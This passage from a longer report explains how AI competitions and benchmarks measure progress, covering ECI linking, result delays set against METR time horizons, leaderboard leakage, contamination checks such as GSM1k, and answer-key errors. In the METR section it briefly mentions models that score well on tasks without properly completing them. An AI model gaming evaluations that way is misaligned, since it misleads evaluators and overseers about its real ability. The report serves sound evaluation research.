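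Some contests left missing results out of the average, so a team could improve its score by not submitting its worst results. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 losing programs could have come first this way, and that in 9% of the tasks, any team could have won. Most of the contests they surveyed published no rule on missing results.

Language models also leave gaps when they refuse a question or run out of time. Counting each gap as zero removes the incentive to skip hard questions, but a low score may then reflect a safety filter more than a lack of ability. Reporting the number of refusals next to the score would help.

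Only 6% of the medical tasks reported whether they used statistical tests, and 7% reported how they handled uncertainty. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free software for these analyses, so organisers no longer have to devise their own methods. When a different system ranks first in a large share of the bootstrap samples, announcing a tie would be more honest.

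### Comparing one year with the next

Yearly contests use new tasks each time, so a higher winning score can mean that the systems have improved or that the tasks were easier. For TREC, a yearly evaluation of text-search systems, Sparck Jones tabulated the best performance in each round from the second to the eighth. A table like this is a useful record, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

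The remedy is to run an old entry on the new tasks. Suppose last year's winner scored 60 and this year's winner scores 66, a raw gain of 6 points. The organisers then run last year's winner on this year's tasks, and it scores only 48 because the new tasks are harder. The gain on the same tasks is therefore 18 points rather than 6.

The linked gain doesn't use last year's score of 60. This helps because winners are often somewhat lucky, and part of the drop from 60 to 48 might be due to luck that raised last year's score. The 18-point gain still has a sampling error, which would be about 6 points with 500 questions, or less if the two systems tend to get the same questions right. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty.

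The better way to compare years is to run the old system, frozen a year ago, on this year's tasks, which it can't have seen. Running the new winner on last year's published tasks would be a poor substitute, because its developer may have trained on them.

Researchers have re-run many winning SAT solvers from past years. These programs work out whether a logical formula can be true, and they have their own competition, in which all entrants get the same problems and hardware. In recent years at least 75% of the problems have been new, according to *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023). For that paper, the team gathered the past winners and ran them all again. In a talk on the project, Biere describes testing 25 winners, the oldest from 1992, on problems from seven different years. The team had to patch some of the old code, and ran everything on the same hardware.

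Biere concludes that "SAT solvers are getting faster and faster", but the order of the winners depends on which year's problems they are run on. On the 2021 problems, Biere and colleagues list the solvers roughly from newest to oldest, with the 2022 winner first. On the 2002 problems, they list the 2019 winner first, ahead of the winners from 2020, 2021 and 2022. This comparison assumes that the lists are in order of performance, as they seem to be. Progress over two decades is obvious on both sets, but the order of neighbouring years is much less certain.

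Re-runs can also show where progress came from. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. With language models, a higher score can come from a better model, a better test harness or a larger budget. Organisers should therefore re-run old models under this year's harness and limits. Otherwise, part of the measured gain may come from the organisers' own improvements.

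All this depends on being able to run the old entry again. Organisers can keep an open-weight model, but once a developer withdraws a closed one, outsiders can no longer run it or use it to link years. Any earlier entry can serve as the link, not just last year's winner, as long as it is still available and its score on the new tasks isn't so low or so high that it carries little information. It would be sensible to re-run several entries, including some open-weight ones, so that one withdrawal doesn't break the series.

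### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests

The research group Epoch AI has a more general solution to the same problem. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score, even though few models have taken all the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. Google DeepMind paid for the work and two of its researchers took part, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as independent. That page gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

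The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

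For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

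Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, and a group of equally capable models scores 73% on P and 38% on Q. The formula puts these models 10 points above P's difficulty and 5 points below Q's, so Q is 15 points harder. If model X was tested only on P, model Y was tested only on Q, and both scored 50%, then Y's capability is 15 points higher than X's, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

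Epoch AI has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so it uses a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. The calculation doesn't use release dates or the computing power behind a model.

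The formula also shows why percentage points are an awkward unit for progress. On the same benchmark, a rise from 48% to 66% and a rise from 78% to 96% are both 18 points, but the second is about two and a half times as large on the ECI scale because gains are harder to make near the top.

Even with data from dozens of benchmarks, the leaders are hard to separate. These are the four highest scores in Epoch AI's data among models released by the end of July 2026:

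| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The first and fourth models are 1.4 points apart, and each model's interval is about 6 points wide. Part of that width may come from uncertainty about the scale, which affects all four models, so the differences between them could be slightly clearer than the intervals suggest, but the order still isn't reliable. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap between first and fourth equals roughly five weeks of progress.

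The index works better for comparing models that are far apart in ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares it with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is consistent with the instability in *The Benchmark Lottery*, because almost any sensible set of tests will put most models in the right order when they range from weak old ones to strong new ones. Two measures can agree closely across the whole collection and still disagree about which model is first. The ECI is therefore more suitable for studying long-run trends, or for estimating how far the models in published studies lag behind the frontier, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) does, than for choosing between this month's leaders.

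The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by calculating separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a model might score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

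Faults in the benchmarks carry over into the index. If developers tune their models for particular benchmarks, the ECI will overestimate those models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the gap between open-weight and closed models is larger than it appears. Some scores come from outside sources that used different test harnesses. Because the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

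A more basic objection is that the distance between two scores depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This matters more for judging whether progress is speeding up than for judging which of two models is stronger.

A yearly competition could use the same method by treating each year's tasks as separate benchmarks. It would have an advantage over the ECI because every score would come from one harness under one set of rules. Each new round would need to include enough old entries to estimate how difficult the new tasks were. Re-running one old entry is enough for a rough link between years, but any peculiarity of that system would distort the estimate.

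## How the calendar delays results, and ways to shorten the delay

Re-running old entries can show how much AI systems have improved, but only up to the latest freeze date. Newer models have no results until the next competition. If a competition freezes its entries on 1 July every year and publishes the results on 1 August, a model released on 30 June has a score a month later, but one released on 2 July has no score for thirteen months.

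### The average wait

Let T be the number of months between freeze dates, and d the number of months from the freeze to the results. A model released at a random moment waits between 0 and T months for the next freeze, or T/2 on average, and then another d months for its score:

average delay = T/2 + d

longest delay = T + d

With T = 12 and d = 1, the average delay is 7 months and the longest is 13. The same formula gives the age of the results when someone reads them. Someone who reads the latest table on a random day sees entries that the organisers froze 7 months earlier on average, or 13 months earlier if the next results are due the next day.

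The formula assumes that developers release models evenly through the year. But a company can time its release to fall just before the freeze if it wants an independent score, or just after if it fears a bad one.

The delay d between the freeze and publication depends on which publication counts. In the 2025 theorem-proving contest, CASC, the live results appeared 22 days after the freeze, and the checked report appeared in a journal a year after the freeze. The average wait was therefore about 6.7 months for the live results and 18 months for the report.

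### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

A measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helps show how much a delay matters. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although the model itself usually finishes several times faster.

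*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of these horizons at about 3.6 months. If the doubling time is D, the longest horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) during a delay of t months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is almost fourfold in 7 months and about twelvefold in 13. If the best model in January can do five-hour tasks and its contest score appears 7 months later, the best models by then should manage tasks of about 19 hours. If the score takes 13 months to appear, they should manage tasks of about 61 hours.

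METR's 2025 estimate was slower, at 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The table shows growth under both estimates, assuming one month from freeze to results. Figures in brackets are for the longest wait.

| Months between freeze dates | Average wait in months (longest) | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 (13) | 3.8 (12) | 2.1 (4.1) |
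| 6 | 4 (7) | 2.2 (3.8) | 1.5 (2.1) |
| 3 | 2.5 (4) | 1.6 (2.2) | 1.3 (1.5) |
| 1 | 1.5 (2) | 1.3 (1.5) | 1.2 (1.2) |

So how late a result is depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. A 7-month wait was 1.1 doublings under the older estimate and is now 1.9. A contest would have to run about twice a year for its results to be no later, measured in doublings, than those of a yearly contest were under the older estimate.

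Progress also comes in jumps, which an average rate hides. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, which is the average wait in a quarterly contest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between the two models. The table would predict a rise to only about 8 hours, a factor of 1.6. But the 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been tiny or more than tenfold.

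### What the doubling time leaves out

The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its collection, removed 15 and revised others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old collection and 131 days on the new one. The trend became steeper because the time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Measured from 2024, the doubling time on the new collection is 89 days. Growth during an average 7-month wait would be 3.1-fold with a doubling time of 131 days and 5.3-fold with a doubling time of 89 days.

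The human times are less of a problem for this calculation. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, even for tasks that few people tried. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the 7-month factor between about 3.4 and 4.5. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

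Equal multiples of task length aren't always equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length. This matters more for comparing today's progress with that of a few years ago than for a delay at current task lengths.

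A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. Developers can train models heavily on such tasks because the reward is easy to calculate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models are improving at this kind of work too, but nobody has a reliable doubling time for it.

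Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what models do in real work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. A constant gap of that size wouldn't change how out of date a delayed result is, because that depends only on growth. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continued, a late result would be less out of date for real work than the table suggests, but the evidence covers only four months at one company.

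The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader estimate, though most of its benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check. At its recent pace, the frontier rises by about 8 points in 7 months. A gain of that size would raise a score of 50% to 85% on a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, or to 66% on one with WeirdML's gentler slope. Eight points is far more than the gap between the leading models in July, so for someone choosing a model, a 7-month delay usually matters much more than the exact order of the entries.

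### The tasks get old too

Organisers have to write the tasks before the freeze, and the models keep improving while they do. *LLM Olympiad* suggests this timetable for a pilot:

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Call for tasks | 4–6 weeks |
| Choosing and sealing the tasks | 4 weeks |
| Call for entries, ending with the freeze | 4–6 weeks |
| Testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Results | To coincide with a workshop |
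| Release of tasks and code | Within 2–4 weeks of the results |

Task writing opens 12 to 16 weeks before the freeze. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models on the first day of writing have about half to three fifths of the horizon that the best models will have at the freeze, so a task written to be hard for the first group may be easier for the second. The committee can drop easy tasks until it seals the collection, 4 to 6 weeks before the freeze.

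This can make the scores less useful, though it doesn't delay them. If the tasks are too easy, the best entries bunch together near full marks and the contest can't separate them. The effect should be manageable over one cycle. Sixteen weeks of progress is about 4 points on Epoch AI's index, enough to raise a score of 50% to between 58% and 71%, depending on how steeply scores on the tasks rise with the index. Task authors can allow for that by aiming for tasks that current models mostly fail. The main difficulty is checking that the models do fail them, because testing a task on a closed model sends the task to the model's developer.

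A test that is always open can also become too easy quickly, so its owner needs to keep writing harder tasks. METR's January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. It acknowledged at the time that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. On 8 May, 14 weeks later, it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

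### The Kaggle reply about deadlines

A deadline also excludes people who would have entered later. Sculley and colleagues respond to this objection by noting that whenever they combined the submissions to a Kaggle contest, the result was little or no better than the best single entries. Combining predictions, for example by averaging them, usually helps when the entries make different mistakes. If it barely helps, the winners have probably found nearly everything that the data and the rules allow.

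Some contests can produce useful results in weeks. In a four-week Kaggle contest, teams predicted how fast molecules of the kind used in mRNA vaccines break down, and they improved on the best previous method by 25%. Their solutions also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest. All the teams had the same data, and a longer contest might have added little.

But the observation covers only entries that teams had already made. Suppose the best of thirty entries scores 70 in July and a combination of all thirty scores 71. If a new model released in September scores 85 on the same tasks, the small gain from combining the July entries would not have helped anyone predict it. The new model was trained differently, perhaps with more computing power, and none of the thirty teams had access to it. For general-purpose models, later releases like this one are most of what a yearly deadline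 misses.

Combining models doesn't always fail. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil's combination of models beat GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost about fifty times as much, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of combining by itself. A better answer to the objection is that evaluations are results "from a point in time", as Sculley and colleagues write elsewhere. A contest can fairly compare the models that existed at the freeze and leave newer ones to another kind of test.

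### More rounds

The obvious way to shorten the delay is to hold the contest more often. MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models, has two rounds a year for each. In 2025 the training results came out in June and November, and the results for running models came out in April and September.

MLPerf can hold several rounds a year fairly easily because its tasks are public and it reuses many of them. Knowing a task in advance doesn't make a chip faster. Companies do tune their software to the tasks, but tuning within the rules is part of what MLPerf measures. A sealed exam needs new questions for every round. If each round had 5 to 10 tasks, as in the olympiad pilot, four rounds a year would need 20 to 40 new tasks, and task writers are already hard to recruit. First Proof has managed three rounds in 2026 with only ten problems in each.

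The timetable is another obstacle to quarterly rounds. The olympiad needs 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing, and a quarter has 13. The organisers would have to start each round before finishing the last one. They could save 4 to 6 weeks by testing public models themselves instead of inviting entries. This would also let them freeze the list of models on the day they seal the tasks, so the tasks would be less out of date.

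Each extra round per year shortens the average wait by less than the one before. Going from one round a year to two cuts the wait by 3 months, and going from two to four cuts it by another 1.5 months. After that, most of the remaining delay is d, the time needed for testing and checking. If checking takes a year, as with CASC's journal report, quarterly rounds would only reduce the average wait for checked results from 18 months to 13.5.

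### A hidden test that is always open

An evaluator can instead keep a set of tasks secret and run every important model on them at release. With no freeze date to wait for, the delay is only the time the evaluator needs. ARC Prize runs both a yearly contest and a leaderboard for new models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization tests a model. Staff first try the model on a small set of tasks to choose suitable software for it. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take a day, but parts of the system often break and staff have to restart. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model scored well without properly doing the task. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

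The actual delays vary much more than that. These are six examples from METR's log, set against the dates on which the developers released the models:

| Model | Public release | METR's result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
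| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

METR can publish a result on the day of a model's release only if the developer gives it access beforehand. The slowest of the six results took about 2.5 months, the same as the average wait in a quarterly contest.

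Some models have no result at all. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it hadn't measured, and it tells readers not to treat its page as a complete record. A model can enter Epoch AI's index only once it has four usable benchmark scores. The strongest models may wait longest, since their scores on many older benchmarks are too high to count.

Results from an open-ended test are also somewhat harder to compare than results from a contest. METR may run different models in different software, and it changed both its tasks and its main testing system in January. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old system, although the effect on the horizons was small. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, partly because some of the older models were no longer available.

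### What repeated testing gives away

When an evaluator reuses a hidden test, developers can learn about it from the questions, which a closed model's developer receives each time. They can also learn about it from the scores, even if nobody ever sees a question.

Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 100 sets of coin-flip answers. About half of the sets will score above 50% by luck. The team keeps those and combines them by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined entry should score about 60% on the test, but it would still score about 50% on new questions, because the team chose the sets only for happening to match the hidden answers.

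An honest developer can produce a milder version of the same effect. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model that would each score 70% in the long run. If their chance errors are independent, the best version should score about 74% on a 500-question test. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, it overstates the model's ability by about 4 points.

Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard shows each team its best score so far and changes it only when a new entry beats it by more than a fixed step. The new score is rounded to the nearest step. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 70, an entry that scores 70.6 leaves the displayed score at 70, while one that scores 72.3 moves it to 72. This hides small lucky gains, so the team can't accumulate them. If the step is 5 points, nearly all of the 100 coin-flip entries get the same reply,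 and the team learns almost nothing about which ones scored higher.

Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable step, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test cases and k the number of entries. This holds even if a team plans every entry around its earlier scores. The number of entries has little effect on the bound. With 500 cases, going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises it by about 13%. But the bound is too loose to be much use for a test of that size, since with 100 entries the expression is 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before multiplying by any constant. The bound is more useful for tests with very many cases, though the rule can still help on small ones.

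The Ladder also hides real improvements that are smaller than the step. It seems most useful where teams submit many times, as in the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which allows 50 submissions per problem. An evaluator that tests each model once, at release, reveals few scores and so probably needs the Ladder less. Sculley and colleagues also cite reassuring research on Kaggle, which found that rankings on its public leaderboards were a very good guide to rankings on data that teams had never been scored on, even with thousands of teams.

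For closed models, leaked questions are probably the bigger risk, and the Ladder doesn't address it. Organizers can partly check for leaks by publishing half of the test and keeping the other half private, as Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark does. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained it on those questions, deliberately or not. This check can't reveal a leak that affected both halves.

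### Updates between contests

Once the organisers of a sealed exam release the tasks and the harness, anyone can run a new model on them straight away. The olympiad's timetable puts this release two to four weeks after the results. Scores from these later runs are no longer sealed, but developers have had little time to train on the tasks if their model comes out within a few weeks of the release, and plenty if it comes out ten months later.

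Organisers can use the next contest to estimate how much contamination may have inflated new models' scores on the published tasks. Suppose a new model beats an old open-weight entry by 20 points on those tasks, but by only 12 on the next year's sealed tasks. Chance or the choice of tasks could explain some of the difference, but if the lead shrank for most new models, contamination would be the likely cause. Organisers could therefore list these early scores separately and replace them after the next contest.

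Another option is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench, a public benchmark, takes new questions every week from sources such as recent news articles and research papers, and keeps the newest ones private. Sculley and colleagues point out that this is expensive to maintain, that many fields lack such a supply of new material, and that changing the questions can change what the test measures. Anything taken from the internet also breaks their rule about leaks, however recent it is.

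The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, had a similar problem. It published two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, on the grounds that AI was changing too quickly for one publication a year. A review can be updated from newer papers, but a competition needs unused questions. Organizers could hold back some of the sealed tasks and run new models on them halfway through the year. With 100 questions in reserve, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so the update could detect a large jump at the frontier but couldn't rank models with similar scores.

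## Re-tests and audits of public benchmarks and leaderboards

Between contests, people compare new models using public benchmarks and leaderboards, where results can appear within days. Researchers have checked these comparisons by tallying which tests companies report, writing new questions for an old test, correcting answer keys and auditing a leaderboard. The best-known checks mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but researchers found some of the same faults in 2026.

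### Which benchmarks companies report

Readers can compare two companies' announcements only if both report the same test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one model's announcement.

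The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, from an American school mathematics contest, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. If companies chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the tenth benchmark about 6% of the time. Many pairs probably share some test, but one or two shared tests are a poor basis for comparing general capability.

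Companies also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Criticism of a test doesn't seem to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came after the report.

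Baack and colleagues looked only at one year of announcements. They left out model cards, the longer documents that often accompany a release, so they may have missed some published scores. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, so some of the fragmentation reflects different products that need different tests. Outside testers such as Epoch AI can fill in some of the missing scores, but someone who reads only the launch announcements will often find little to compare.

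### New questions for an old test

Even when two models have scores on the same benchmark, one may have seen more of the questions in training. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this with GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. One new problem asks what price Lee needs per share to make $24 on six shares that cost $40 each.

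The writers drafted 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A further audit reduced the set to 1,375. Zhang and colleagues then dropped more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports two checks of whether its new problems were as hard as those in GSM8K. In one, people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In the other, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

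The largest drop in accuracy from the old problems to the new ones was 8 percentage points in the final paper by Zhang and colleagues. An earlier version gave 13, and a web summary still shows that figure. For a model that scores around 90%, the margin of error on the difference between two tests of this size is about 2.4 points. A drop of 8 points is much too large to be luck, but a drop of 1 or 2 could be.

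The drops matter for comparisons mainly because they were unequal. If two models both score 80% on GSM8K, but one loses 8 points on new problems and the other loses none, they are not equally good at solving such problems. Zhang and colleagues found consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families, and large ones among some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models. But the frontier models of 2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, did about as well on the new problems as on the old, so a customer choosing among them would not have been misled much.

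Memorised questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8K's problems, which should be higher if the model had trained on them. Models that were more likely to produce the text tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was modest (the paper reports 0.36, as a correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but was not especially likely to produce the text. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or on feedback that revealed how to solve these problems. The Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores hardly fell. Searching the training data for test questions, even when a developer allows it, is therefore not enough to tell whether a score is inflated.

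Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may have learned to solve such problems in general, so having seen some of them makes no difference. Alternatively, the leading developers may have cleaned their training data more carefully. This second explanation is less plausible, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data only for its largest model.

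Like a sealed exam, GSM1k used new questions and a single harness. But the testers queried closed models between 16 April and 10 July 2024, so the developers received the questions at different times. By Kaggle's rule, the test counted as leaked after the first query. The team kept a small reserve of unused problems in case of a leak. It also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Repeating the experiment today would reveal little about frontier models, because they would solve nearly all the problems in both GSM1k and GSM8K.

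The AI company Imbue did a broader check of the same kind. It removed faulty questions from 11 public multiple-choice datasets and had people write private versions of them. All the models it tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Imbue's own model, scored highly on both the public and the private questions. This result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found for the strongest models, but Imbue had an interest in it, and scores near the top leave little room for models to differ.

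### Why image classifiers kept their order

GSM1k followed the design of a 2019 image-recognition study by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Researchers had for years chosen models by their scores on the same ImageNet test images, so those scores might no longer have reflected real ability. Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and tested a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the order of the models stayed nearly the same, and a gain on the old images went with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder and that years of reuse had not invalidated the old test.

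*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared teams' public leaderboard scores with their scores on hidden data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. It found little sign that repeated submissions had substantially inflated the public scores.

These two results are good evidence that a test can stay reliable after a lot of reuse. They also make the coin-flip example from the previous section look like a worst case, because real teams mostly submit programs they have reason to think are better, rather than submitting random answers and keeping the lucky ones.

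Information about the test can reach image classifiers and language models in different ways, though. The classic ImageNet classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images, separate from the test images. Their designers could learn about the test only through scores, each a single number. A language model may have trained on the test questions or on thousands of similar practice problems. Neither 2019 study examined those routes.

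A flaw that affects every model equally lowers their scores without changing their ranking, as with the new ImageNet images. The ranking changes when one developer's model has seen more of the test than another's, which is more likely when each developer assembles its own training data and keeps it secret, as most frontier developers do. But frontier models' scores dropped only slightly on GSM1k, which suggests that the ranking of the top language models can also stay the same, at least on an easy test of one skill.

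### Wrong answers in the answer key

Once models get nearly everything right, mistakes in the test start to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed ambiguous or impossible questions. One flawed GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of cows, then has a farmer divide new cows among "each of the twenty stalls".

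Of the 300 GSM8K questions checked, 26 were removed and one was corrected. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors came from faults in the test. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. These counts of bad questions are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the faulty one.

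The same group later released a cleaned version of the whole GSM8K test as GSM8K-Platinum. Cleaning can separate models that had tied. Suppose models A and B each get 10 of 300 questions wrong. A makes 2 real mistakes and loses 8 marks to faulty questions, while B makes 7 and loses 3. They tie on the original test, but after cleaning A has 2 errors and B has 7. Cleaning separates tied models only if the better one lost more marks to faulty questions. If two models lost the same number, the gap between them would hardly change.

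Faulty questions may well lower a better model's score more, because it might work out the right answer and be marked wrong, while a model that had memorised the test would repeat the official mistake. The average model lost only about 5 marks on the 27 faulty GSM8K questions, so models usually gave the official answer anyway. Some of those questions probably had one natural reading that every model chose, and some answers may have come from memory.

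Removing faulty questions from a benchmark eliminates false errors, but the remaining errors can be too few to distinguish models with similar scores. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, OpenAI's o1 made 2 errors at its high setting and the November version of GPT-4o made 7. If the two models were equally accurate and never failed the same question, they would split nine errors at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. Mistral Small made 19 errors, which is much clearer evidence of a difference from o1.

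*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found the same problem with current models on a task in which a program must decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. Frontier language models gained ten points over successive rounds of label correction, while older systems gained barely one point in the round that the paper added. Most of the newer models' lead became visible only after the labels were corrected. Once systems pass 90% on this task, label errors largely determine their ranking.

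*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that earlier models had failed to recognise. When corrected labels were accepted as well as the original ones, the best of 103 models scored 70.5% instead of 62.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images for which the test had no correct answer. Under a stricter rule, which accepted only labels for objects in the picture, models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

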